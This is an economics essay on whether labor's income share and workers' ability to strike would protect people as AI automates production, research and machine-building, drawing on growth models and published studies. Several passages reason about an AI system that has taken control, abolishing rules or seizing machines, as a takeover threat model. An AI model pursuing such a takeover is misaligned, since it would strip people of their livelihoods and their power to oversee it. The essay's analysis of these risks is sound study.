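If automation takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period, it never reaches the last one. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask when to expect this pattern. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. Korinek and Suh divide jobs into very small tasks, such as noticing confusion on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. As computing improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks.

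If human tasks have no upper limit of complexity, there will always be some that machines can't do. With a suitable long tail of hard tasks, steady progress in computing automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and the economy follows the path that Aghion and colleagues describe. But a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. If that limits how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually pass the limit and automate every task.

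To see what happens as automation advances, suppose ρ is still −1, capital is fixed at 9 units, and labor is fixed at 1. People can do every task, and machines can do a growing fraction of them. On the tasks machines can do, a unit of capital produces as much as a unit of labor.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share | Strike loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
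| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% | 100% |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% | 100% |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% | 100% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 100% |
| 99% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 100% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |

At first automation raises wages, because people concentrate on the tasks where they are scarce. Once about 70% of tasks are automated, people crowd into too few tasks and the wage falls. At 90%, each remaining human task has as much labor as each automated task has capital. After that, some people have to do work that machines do just as well, so a worker earns the same as a machine. Korinek and Suh find the same threshold in their model, where wages can collapse while some tasks still need people.

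Between the last two rows, output, wages and the labor share stay the same while the strike loss drops from 100% to 10%. The economy stops depending on people once machines can do the final tasks, and the usual statistics would not show the change. Even before that, few workers have much leverage. When machines can do 99% of tasks, a tenth of the workforce can do the remaining 1%, so a strike by the other nine tenths would reduce output by only about 9%.

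In reality capital grows, because automation makes investment more profitable, and the added capital makes labor scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If the tail of hard tasks is thick enough, accumulation outpaces automation and wages rise forever. If automation becomes complete, wages collapse however much people save. Capital can then keep growing without workers, and the labor share falls toward zero. In the example, the labor share would be 1% with 99 units of capital instead of 9.

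Korinek and Suh simulate complete automation within 20 years and within 5, a range they take from a May 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Output grows about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario, and wages collapse as automation nears completion. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks unautomated. Wages collapse there too but recover once capital catches up. So a sharp fall in wages would not prove that people were about to become unnecessary.

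### A high labor share that doesn't last

Jones and Tonetti's projections show how little we can infer about the labor share's future from its level today. They simulate each of their two cases with three endings. If people always keep 3% of tasks, the labor share eventually rises to 100%. If the fraction of tasks people do shrinks toward zero without reaching it, the share stays at a little under two thirds. If machines can eventually do everything, it falls to zero. When machines improve at their historical pace, growth and income are nearly the same in all three versions for the next 75 years. All three also fit the same data from 1950 to 2023, when the automated fraction of tasks more than doubled and the labor share fell only from 65% to 58%.

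The rising wages that make the task model attractive also strengthen the incentive to replace workers. Automation could therefore become complete without any breakthrough that makes robots cheaper, as Trammell and Korinek show in their 2025 revision. This requires only that someone can build a machine for every human job at some price. Suppose a machine that does the last human job costs twenty times as much per hour as a worker. If wages grow by 4% a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 75 years. At 2% a year, it takes about 150.

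Nottingham reluctantly reaches the same conclusion in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*. She had hoped that people could stay ahead by using AI to become more capable and take on ever more complex tasks. But she finds it "pretty sobering" that somebody gains by automating human work as long as human wages are significant.

A society could refuse to automate some jobs. Korinek and Suh give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep labor scarce and wages growing even when machines could do everything. This would work as a labor-market policy, but it is much weaker as protection against a takeover, because the jobs stay reserved for people only while people can enforce the rule, and an AI that had taken control could abolish it. Until then the judges' authority might matter a good deal, but it comes from law, and a production function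 would not measure it.

### Will new tasks keep people necessary?

The most common reply to worries about automation is that new kinds of work keep appearing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built this into a growth model, which Aghion and colleagues summarize. In their model, research can either automate existing tasks or discover new ones. If it creates new tasks for people as fast as it automates old ones, the automated fraction stays constant, and so can the labor share. Nottingham relays Trammell's version of the argument, which is that many people today do narrow versions of work that would once have been classed as that of a "scribe" or a "philosopher" and made up under 1% of all tasks.

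Korinek and Suh answer that the new tasks are only new combinations of older, smaller ones. Writing prompts for AI systems recently became a job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before. If machines can do every small task that people can do, they can do any new job made up of those tasks as soon as it appears.

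This reply assumes that jobs divide into small parts that stay the same, and that a machine able to do every part can also combine them. Korinek and Suh don't prove either assumption, but the history of new work doesn't refute them, because earlier machines could do only what they were designed for. A loom, for example, could not do the new jobs that cheaper cloth created. New tasks protect workers only if people start out better at them than machines, or if customers insist on having a person do them.

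Jones and Tonetti argue that if all tasks are essential complements, adding one can reduce output, because it adds another weak link. They therefore treat most innovation as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have tilled soil by hand, with an ox and a plow, and with a satellite-guided tractor. On that view, much of what looks like new work is a procedure that firms will drop when they find a cheaper one.

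New tasks could support wages without making a strike very powerful. Suppose machines can do everything the economy needed ten years ago, and people work only at tasks invented since. If the people all stop working, the machines can go back to producing without those tasks. The labor share might have been 60% before the strike, but the strikers could take away only what the new tasks had added to output.

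## Research is automated but production still needs people

Machines might take over research long before they can do most physical work. Of the eleven job groups in one study that Trammell and Korinek cite, scientists and researchers are the most exposed to language models. Machines could then improve technology without people while people still earn most of the income from production. According to the original remark about strikes, a significant labor share is reassuring and self-improving capital is worrying, so it is unclear what the remark implies about an economy that has both.

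### Growth when machines do the research

In the standard model of growth through research, output is roughly proportional to AL, where L is labor and A now stands for labor-augmenting technology. Technology improves at the rate

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

where R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. The parameter β shows how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. The parameter λ shows how much additional researchers help. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

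If the number of researchers, R, stays the same, growth slows as ideas get harder to find. Growth holds steady only if R keeps rising, and it then equals λ/β times the growth rate of R.

Now suppose machines do the research. R becomes research capital, which grows in step with output and is therefore proportional to AL. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

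Better technology makes further ideas harder to find, but it also pays for more machines to look for them. If λ is smaller than β, the first effect is stronger and growth slows unless the population grows. If λ equals β, growth is constant. If λ is larger, each improvement speeds up the next and growth is hyperbolic.

For example, suppose λ − β is 0.5, the population is constant and technology grows by 2% a year at first. Technology doubles after 29 years, again after another 21, and again after another 15. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after 100 years, or after 20 years if technology grows by 10% a year at first. Some limit would take effect before then.

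Production needs workers throughout. As long as capital keeps up with effective labor, the labor share stays constant, wages rise as fast as technology, and a complete strike stops all output. So capital can improve itself, even explosively, in an economy with a labor share of 60%.

But if research raised effective labor faster than capital could grow, the labor share would fall toward zero, as in the task model. Output would then grow no faster than capital, or at most 22% a year in that example, unless people invested more or research also made the machines more productive.

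### Estimates of the feedback

Whether growth explodes depends on whether λ/β is above one. Along a steady path, this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately. Trammell and Korinek collect four estimates. The last column shows what each would imply if it held for the whole economy.

| Field | λ/β | How economists obtained it | Effect of automating research alone |
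|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | about 1/3 | Technology grew about a third as fast as research effort | With 1% population growth, technology growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year |
| Whole economy, corrected for researcher quality | about 3/5 | Average ability fell as a larger share of people went into research | With 1% population growth, it rises from 0.6% to 1.5% a year |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | Chip efficiency grew five times as fast as the chip research workforce | Hyperbolic growth |
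| AI software | above 1 | The computation needed for a given capability halved about every year, while the number of researchers grew a little more slowly | Hyperbolic growth |

The correction in the second row matters for AI because a company can run many copies of its best model, whereas a growing human profession has to recruit less able people. AI might also have a higher λ than humans, because a larger AI system may be better at research than several small ones that have to communicate, and a lower β, because the larger system may be able to combine more ideas at once than a human brain can.

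The figure for semiconductors is probably too high because it assumes, as Trammell and Korinek note, that chip research doesn't benefit from discoveries in other industries.

The software figure has a similar weakness, since it counts researchers but not the computers they use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates come from a period when computing power grew very fast, so they may credit software with progress that depended on more chips. The estimates also measure how much computing power it takes to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much it takes to run a finished one.

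*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects figures on the growth of AI research. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If staff therefore count for a third of research effort and chips for the rest, effort has grown about threefold a year. Estimates of software progress at the largest scale range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which puts λ/β between 0.8 and 2.1. A commonly cited estimate of threefold progress puts it almost exactly at one, so we can't tell from the available data whether the feedback is strong enough.

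Even a low ratio allows a large temporary burst of technological progress. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, a ratio of about 0.31, and still finds that a decade of rapidly growing AI research effort could raise technology to around 50 times its earlier level. Such a burst would eventually slow down, but people might lose their bargaining position before then.

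### Technologies that speed up one another

A single ratio also leaves out how different technologies help each other. For example, better software helps design better chips, which can then run more software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a model with many fields of research. Progress in each field can speed up research in the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

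For example, suppose there are only two fields, software and chips. A 1% improvement in either field raises the output of new ideas by 0.7% in that field and by 0.4% in the other. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below one. But if both improve by 1%, the output of new ideas in each rises by 1.1%, so growth speeds up. With more fields and unequal effects, growth speeds up if the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects, which measures how strongly the whole network feeds back on itself, is above one.

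In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate only 5% of the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point where its equations go to infinity, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. The result depends on assumptions about feedback that nobody has measured well, but it is a reason not to rely on the labor share, because people would still be doing nearly all the work outside software research when the acceleration began.

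Cunningham and colleagues test only the feedback that runs through AI software. They multiply the effects of research effort on algorithms, of better algorithms on AI, and of better AI on research effort. AI progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips if the product is above one.

Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out, or about three fifths of what is needed. The estimate relies on AI engineers' own reports of how much the tools help them, and the gain seems to be rising. In a METR note (2026), two of the same researchers call the calibration "very loose" and do not rule out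 a long and rapid acceleration.

The test is especially useful for judging a strike because it holds the supply of chips fixed. If people stopped making chips, this software feedback would be most of what remained. Researchers at Forethought put the chance that it could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for making more chips. A strike at the chip factories would shut down the two feedbacks they consider stronger. In the example with two fields, the strike would leave software with a feedback of 0.7, and the explosion would die out.

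### Research during a strike

A strike would stop production immediately, but research could go on with the machines that already exist. Suppose that every worker stops and that research machines wear out at 25% a year with no replacements. After t years the remaining capital is e^(−0.25t) of what it was, and the research effort it supports is e^(−0.25λt) of what it was. Adding up this effort over all future years gives

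remaining research effort = 1/(λ × 0.25) years at the present rate

That is four years' worth at λ = 1 and eight at λ = 0.5. The total is larger at the lower λ because each machine adds less to research, so research slows less when machines break. Poor returns to scale therefore make an explosion less likely but also make research harder to stop.

People couldn't win a strike by waiting for the machines to wear out. If the machines wore out at 25% a year, a year-long strike would reduce that year's research by only about 12% at λ = 1 and about 6% at λ = 0.5. Chips that last five to seven years would wear out more slowly than that, and the owners could also move computing power from customers to research. If research used a quarter of their computers before the strike, moving the rest over would raise the total research done during an indefinite strike to sixteen years' worth at the pre-strike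 rate, for either value of λ.

These numbers hold only if power and repairs continue without people. If they don't, research stops at once.

Four or eight years of effort does not mean four or eight years of steady progress, because ideas keep getting harder to find and output no longer grows to pay for more machines. If technology was growing at a rate g when the strike began, then by the time the machines have worn out it will have multiplied by

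[1 + β × g × remaining effort]^(1/β)

With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and growth of 10% a year, the remaining effort is 5.3 years' worth and technology improves by about 41% during the strike. This is a lot of progress, but not an explosion. At the 1.2% a year that Jones and Tonetti found for American productivity, the same improvement would take nearly 29 years.

AI software could do better, because each improvement lets the same chips do more research. The number of virtual researchers then rises with better software and falls as chips fail. Working through the equation, software progress runs away during the strike only if

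g × (1 − β/λ) > 0.25

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency at the start. If λ/β is 1.2, software must already be improving about 4.5-fold a year. If λ/β is 2, 1.65-fold is enough. Estimates of current progress, from 2.5-fold to tenfold, fall on both sides of the first threshold and above the second. If λ/β is below one, no starting speed is high enough. A strike that stops chip production can therefore prevent an explosion if the feedback is weak or only slightly stronger than necessary, but not if it is much stronger.

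### Could the research replace the strikers?

A robot design can't replace workers until someone builds the robot. If people also do the work in robot factories, AI systems could finish excellent designs during the strike but have no way to produce the robots. They also couldn't build and test prototypes, and a robot arm that works well in simulation can still jam when built.

A strike would be less effective if many robots already existed and lacked only good software, because AI systems could improve them during the strike and put them to work without opening a factory. If Cotra is right that today's robots are held back mainly by their software, a strike could fail within months, but if Lee is right that hands, durability and repairs are also serious obstacles, the AI systems would need new hardware from the factories that people had left.

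A software explosion also might not produce good robot software. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become superhuman at tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer but still lack the data it needs for practical work. Even within AI development, progress could come in spurts. If a process has two necessary steps that each take half the computing time, making one infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed.

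Much of the replacement could happen before any strike, while people are still building whatever the research produces. Trammell and Korinek expect automated research to bring forward machines that can do all production work. Slides from April 2025 for an earlier version of *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opened by quoting a stronger claim, that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks", including robotics. That claim is too strong if some of the bottlenecks are too few factories or slow physical tests, but more and better research should still bring those machines sooner.

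People would have little immediate reason to stop building the robots, because their wages would be rising quickly and the labor share could be as high as ever. A strike would be most effective before there were enough robots to run the power plants and factories, but that is also when well-paid workers would be hardest to persuade that they were in danger.

### What research might still need from people

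All of this assumes that machines can do research without people, which may be wrong. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, begins with several researchers' observation that AI agents contribute to advanced research on their own but so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. AI systems may lack what researchers call taste, the ability to choose which questions are worth pursuing. If so, more computing power would add less and less, because progress would be limited by the few people with good judgment.

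That would give some power over research to people, but only to a few. AI companies could keep operating during a general strike if their own researchers kept working.

Learning by doing would help ordinary workers more. Much useful knowledge, such as why a part fails or what customers do with a product, comes from making and using things. Trammell and Korinek suggest that this information may complement research, so that even millions of virtual Einsteins would eventually run short of it. The flow of new information would then depend on how much the economy produces. A strike would cut off that flow, and research would slow down well before the computers wore out. How soon it slowed would depend on how much unused data the AI systems had stored.

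Research can also be slow because one experiment has to finish before the next can begin. If so, adding researchers moves the growth rate toward a ceiling but never above it, and automating research gets the economy there sooner. Better technology might raise the ceiling by making each experiment faster, but Trammell and Korinek say we can only speculate about how much. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 1/3 doesn't settle the matter, because λ and β could both be very low or both very high.

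Slow experiments make an explosion less likely, but they don't necessarily make AI systems depend on people. Most experiments in AI research run on computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A shortage of computing power for experiments would slow research whether or not people were on strike. Many physical experiments, however, still need someone to prepare samples or repair equipment.

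Some growth models also include an economic limit on the pace of invention. A company earns money from an invention only until a better one replaces it, so if inventions come too quickly, investing in the next one stops being profitable. This could restrain companies in a competitive market, but not an AI system or a government that wanted the technology for power rather than profit.

The most explicit argument that AI will always need human work comes from Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*. People evaluate AI systems' answers, write grading standards, audit results and deal with unusual cases. This work builds up a stock of capability that makes AI reliable enough to use. The stock loses value as software changes, new situations arise and organizations change their standards, so people must keep renewing it. In the model's steady state, the fraction of workers who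 do this is

γδ / [γδ + (1 − α)(r + δ)]

where γ is the percentage by which output rises when the capability stock rises by 1%, δ is the fraction of the stock that goes out of date each year, r is the interest rate and α is capital's share in ordinary production. The fraction is positive whenever δ is. Ansari and colleagues' calibration puts it at 5 to 7% in the long run.

The "labor share" here is a share of workers, not of income. Everyone else in the model works in ordinary production, which by assumption cannot run without labor. Another assumption is that only people can renew the stock. If AI systems could evaluate one another well enough, the demand for human evaluators could disappear even if the stock still went out of date.

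Human evaluators would have little leverage even if the model were right. Suppose γ is 0.05, δ is 30%, r is 5% and α is one third, so that 6% of workers are evaluators. If they all stopped working and everyone else continued, output would be only about 2% lower after a year and 8.5% lower after five years. An AI system that no longer cared what people want might lose even less, because part of the evaluators' work is to tell AI systems about new laws, company policies and customers' preferences.

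## Machines build machines while people supply services

The strongest counterexample to the idea that a steady labor share protects people comes from Trammell and Korinek's 2025 revision. In it, machines build more machines without human help, and people work only in the sector that supplies consumers. Labor keeps a constant share of income, yet a strike doesn't slow the growth of capital. In the earlier examples where people keep a large share of income, they also help make the machines, so a long enough strike leaves the machines to wear out.

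### The two-sector model

Suppose a fraction s of all capital, K, makes new capital. Each unit that does this makes A new units a year, and a fraction d of the whole stock wears out. Each year the stock then grows by

sAK − dK

The rest of the capital works with people to produce consumption, C, which includes both goods and services:

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α)

Labor appears only in the second equation. Because that equation is Cobb-Douglas, people earn a share 1 − α of consumption no matter how much capital there is.

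Let s be 0.6, A be 0.5, d be 10% and α be 0.4. Every year the machines build 30% as many new machines as already exist and 10% wear out, so the stock grows by 20%. If the workforce stays the same size, consumption grows by roughly 8% a year, which is 0.4 times 20%. (Trammell and Korinek's formula gives 12% because it leaves out depreciation.) Wages rise as fast as consumption.

Labor earns 60% of consumption, but total output also includes the new machines, which need a price before they can be added to consumption. Suppose consumption is worth 100, so people earn 60 and the capital in the consumption sector earns 40. That capital is 40% of the whole stock, and the other 60% builds machines. Owners can move capital to whichever sector pays more, so a unit must earn the same in both, and the capital that builds machines must earn 60. Machines are built with capital alone, so the new machines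 are worth 60. Total output is 160, of which people earn 60, or 37.5%.

Machines multiply much faster than consumption grows, but that share stays constant too because the price of a machine falls by more than 10% a year. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell gave a more extreme example. If every robot could turn into 100 robots within a year, the rate of return measured in robots would be around 10,000%. Measured in things people consume, it would be far lower if robots were quickly getting cheaper. So income statistics could look fairly ordinary while the machines multiplied.

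### A strike that speeds up the machines

If everyone stops working, consumption falls to zero at once. Capital keeps growing at 20% a year, because the equation for its growth doesn't contain labor.

It could even grow faster. The 40% of capital that used to serve consumers is now idle, and if its owners can use it to build machines instead, s rises to one and capital grows by 40% a year. After a three-year strike, capital would be about 2.7 times its starting level, compared with 1.7 times if people had kept working.

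Whether a strike hurts the owners depends on what they want, because it eliminates 100% of consumption but none of the new capital. Human owners who want meals and holidays lose everything they were going to buy and would probably settle quickly, while an AI system that wants more machines, computers or power plants loses nothing. The strike-loss formula can't distinguish these cases because it includes only one good.

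The labor share can also change without any change in dependence on human labor. If owners put 90% of capital into building machines instead of 60%, capital grows by 35% a year, and labor still earns 60% of consumption but only 13% of total output. A strike would not slow the growth of capital in either case.

Trammell and Korinek call this model an edge case and set it aside, because labor's share stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the consumption sector is exactly one. The table varies this elasticity and keeps the example's other numbers the same.

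| Elasticity in the consumption sector | Labor's share of consumption at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years | Growth of capital during a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60% | 79% | 94% | at least 20% a year |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | at least 20% a year |
| 1.25 | 60% | 42% | 20% | at least 20% a year |

So the labor share is constant only by coincidence, but the strike's weakness doesn't depend on that coincidence. The top row is arguably more troubling than the edge case, since after 50 years people earn 94% of consumption and about 85% of total output, and capital still doesn't depend on them. The strike fails because labor's share in building machines is zero, which can't be seen from a figure for the whole economy.

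No real economy has reached this point. Trammell told Patel that the capital share in American computers and electronics is around 50% once you count the whole supply chain, so people still earn about half the value of the most advanced machines. But he and Korinek suggest the model might be the limiting case of a familiar trend, in which manufacturing uses more and more capital while consumer services still need people.

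### When can machines multiply on their own?

The model assumes that capital can make capital. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, work out when this would be true. In their model, every sector combines ordinary machinery with tasks that either people or robots can do. Robots can do any task, though perhaps too badly for anyone to pay for the work.

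The condition for self-replication is that one unit of robot work could produce more than one unit of new robot work if ordinary machinery were free and unlimited. If this condition holds, robots can multiply without people as long as machinery is cheap enough.

In Ray and Mookherjee's example, machinery and tasks are complements in robot production, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. With unlimited machinery, each unit of human work on these tasks yields two units of robot work. If a robot does a fraction ν of what a person does, each unit of robot work yields 2ν units. Robots that are 40% as productive as people would replace only 80% of the robot work they used up, so the robots would dwindle. At 60%, they would produce 1.2 units for every unit used. The threshold is one half, so robots could start to multiply on their own while still much worse than people at the work. If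 the elasticity is one or more, robots can always multiply on their own, because enough machinery can make up for their low productivity.

When ν is one half or less, firms in the example never use robots, the economy stops growing in the long run, and the labor share stays at 50%. More generally, if the condition fails and machinery and tasks are complements, the labor share stays above zero. Making robots still requires people, so robots get more expensive as wages rise, which limits automation. The strike argument holds in this case, because a strike would also stop robot production.

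If the condition holds and some households are patient enough to keep saving, income grows without limit and every growing sector approaches full automation. The labor share falls to zero, though wages may still rise forever. This can happen even when capital and labor are poor substitutes within most industries.

But the labor share's fall to zero depends on consumers' tastes. Ray and Mookherjee assume that people who get very rich eventually divide their spending among goods in fixed proportions. If consumers instead keep moving toward goods that need people, the labor share can survive. In one of their examples, consumers spread their spending evenly over a growing list of goods, and machines take over the oldest ones. Machines alone make 10 of the goods when the list has 100, and 100 when it has 10,000. Goods that need people therefore grow from 90% of spending to 99%, even though every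 good is eventually fully automated.

Ray and Mookherjee think it would take unusual tastes to produce this result. They also consider "protected" goods that by their nature need a person, such as live music. As wages rise, these goods become increasingly expensive relative to other goods, and if consumers cut back on them enough, labor's share of income still falls to zero.

### Will people go on paying for human service?

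In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about human work. He predicts that as machines make ordinary products cheap, people will spend more in what he calls the relational sector, where part of a service's value comes from having a human provide it. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. He claims only that the labor share will remain substantial, not that it will stay at its present level.

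His historical evidence is the long shift from farming to manufacturing and then to services. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, whose estimates he cites, attribute more than 75% of this shift to people wanting different things as they got richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Rich households also still buy more services from people. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for things such as eating out, entertainment and education.

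Imas also has evidence from an experiment in which he and Graelin Mandel sold art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of an AI-generated print by only 21%. Starbucks is a less formal example. It automated more of its coffee-making, decided that having fewer workers had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store.

This evidence shows that richer people buy more services that currently need people. It is weaker evidence that they would insist on a person once a machine could do the job equally well. A restaurant needs cooks today whether or not the diners care who cooks. The sectors Imas has in mind employ nearly 50 million Americans, but that figure includes everyone who works in them. He told Patel that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational, and he would like researchers to ask customers what they'd pay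 for the same service with and without the human part. A doctor's job might survive because patients want a person to tell them the diagnosis, even if machines do everything else.

Trammell comes to a more pessimistic conclusion in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), but he begins with a very good argument for the other side. Suppose consumers' satisfaction from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services is

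10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most one. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth to consumers, so if L stays at 1, labor receives 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. Human services account for nearly all spending when K is 10 because people have so many machine-made goods that a little more is worth almost nothing.

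The same example shows that such a labor share might be a poor measure of dependence. At K = 10, consumers spend 99% of their money on services, but a complete strike that removed those services would reduce their satisfaction by only about 6%. A high labor share guaranteed a high strike loss when there was only one good, but it doesn't here.

Trammell thinks the labor share will probably fall toward zero anyway, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predict that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their money on singers. Today, singers still get a negligible share of spending, because people invented cars and smartphones. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as other drinks appeared. Advanced AI could do much of the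 inventing.

He also argues that human services take up customers' time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if it's free. Human services also compete with other things that may stay valuable, including natural beaches, longer lives and military equipment, which countries want more of when their rivals have more. Performers' share of the economy is still small. Wages in the arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of American GDP, compared with 1.2% for the whole mining industry.

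Imas and Trammell both cite a study by Joachim Hubmer, which finds that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labor to produce. By itself, this should have raised the labor share as the country got richer, but the share fell because technology created more uses for capital. Imas stresses the first finding and Trammell the second.

Imas objected in the interview that performers are the wrong comparison because relational work is much broader, and he's right that we can learn little about nurses from singers. But we can't settle the question from how rich people spend today either. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell points out that a rich person in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 a year spends money in 2026, since most of what the American buys didn't exist then. Until someone measures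 what customers would pay to keep a person involved, labor shares of 5% and 40% both seem possible.

### Where the customers get their money

Even if Imas is right, this kind of labor share protects people very little, because the customers for human services are other humans. Patel observes that people in such an economy would pay one another for services and also buy things from the machines, but the machines wouldn't buy coffee from a human barista. Imas himself sees no reason to think an AI acting on its own behalf would prefer to deal with people.

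The effect on wages is easy to calculate. Suppose people spend 60% of their income on services that other people provide without machines, and 40% on goods that machines make without people. People also own all the machines, which earn them 40. Total wages must equal 60% of people's total income:

wages = 0.6 × (wages + 40)

Wages are therefore 60, total income is 100, and the labor share is 60%. But wages in this economy are always one and a half times what people earn from their machines. If an AI took half the machines and spent nothing on human services, wages would fall to 30, and if it took all of them, wages would fall to zero. People could still teach and nurse one another and pay for it in their own currency, but that money wouldn't buy anything the machines made, so they would have to grow food by hand, if they still had land.

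The labor share is high here because people own the machines, so it can't also be what stops an AI from taking those machines. A forecaster reassured by a labor share of 60% would be relying on that ownership, which a takeover would end.

Horses are in a similar position today. Trammell and Korinek note that total spending on horses has never come close to zero, even though motor vehicles replaced them in most of their work. People now keep horses largely because they like them, which gives the horses no power over their owners. Unlike horses, human workers can organize, but a strike by teachers, nurses and cooks would mainly hurt the people they serve.

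The workers would have some power if a few rich people owned the machines and still wanted human service, but that power could be weak. In Trammell's example, owners who refused to settle with the workers would lose only about 6% of their satisfaction, and those who cared more about building machines than about going to concerts would lose less.

Wealth might also shift to those owners without a takeover. Trammell argues that people who never feel they have enough capital save more, so in the long run they own most of it. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 20% a year while the other's grows by 10%. After 25 years, the first group has about 90% of the total. If that group spends almost everything on more machines, the labor share falls even though everyone else still likes human service as much as before.

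Imas replies that great industrialists have usually wanted admiration as well as wealth, and that many eventually built libraries. Trammell agrees that heirs and foundations have broken up large fortunes in the past, but he is less sure this would continue if the owners could live forever. An AI system that owned machines wouldn't have to die or leave them to anyone.

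## Capital that reproduces and improves itself without people

The more worrying case in the original remark about strikes is one where machines can do every kind of work, including research and building more machines. They could then make up for the work lost to a strike by building more machines, and they would need less and less time to do it.

### Growth from machines alone

In the simplest version, people and machines are perfect substitutes:

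Y = AK + BL

Trammell and Korinek point out that if people can either consume output or turn it into machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose there are 80 machines at first and each can build half a machine a year, so together they produce 40 units of output. People produce another 60. People and owners together invest 30% of output, 5% of the machines wear out each year, and neither technology nor the workforce changes.

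| Year | Output | Total wages | Labor share | Time machines need to make up for a complete strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 9 years |
| 10 | 323 | 60 | 19% | 2 years |
| 20 | 931 | 60 | 6% | 8 months |
| 50 | 19,264 | 60 | 0.3% | 11 days |

Growth settles at 10% a year, which is 30% of one half, minus the 5% that wears out. This growth needs no inventions. When machines need workers to run them, each additional machine adds less than the one before, and growth from investment alone dies out. Here machines run without workers, so the thousandth adds as much as the first. The main requirement is that machines copy themselves fast enough. If each one built only a sixth of a machine a year, investment from their own output would only replace the machines that wear out.

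The last column assumes that the owners keep investing 30% of what is left during the strike. They could invest more and recover sooner.

The same arithmetic determines which research is more valuable. A 1% improvement in either machines or workers raises output by 1% of that input's share of output. In year 0, improving workers is therefore worth 1.5 times as much as improving machines by the same percentage, but by year 20, improving machines is worth more than 14 times as much as improving workers. If both kinds of research cost the same, research shifts to capital-augmenting technology, the reverse of what happened in the industrial age. Once A rises, growth speeds up and the labor share falls even faster. Trammell and Korinek find that under standard assumptions about how people trade present for future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent this.

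### When growth becomes hyperbolic

Machines might do all the research before they are perfect substitutes for people in production. To cover the cases in between, let A now stand for technology that makes everything more productive, and hold the workforce constant:

Y is proportional to A × K^α

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × K^ξ

The exponents α and ξ show how much a 1% increase in capital raises production and research, and β again shows how much harder ideas get to find. If people invest a constant share of output, capital grows in step with output, so K is proportional to A × K^α. Solving for K makes it proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting that into the second equation gives

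growth rate of A = c × A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

up to a constant. Growth is hyperbolic if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

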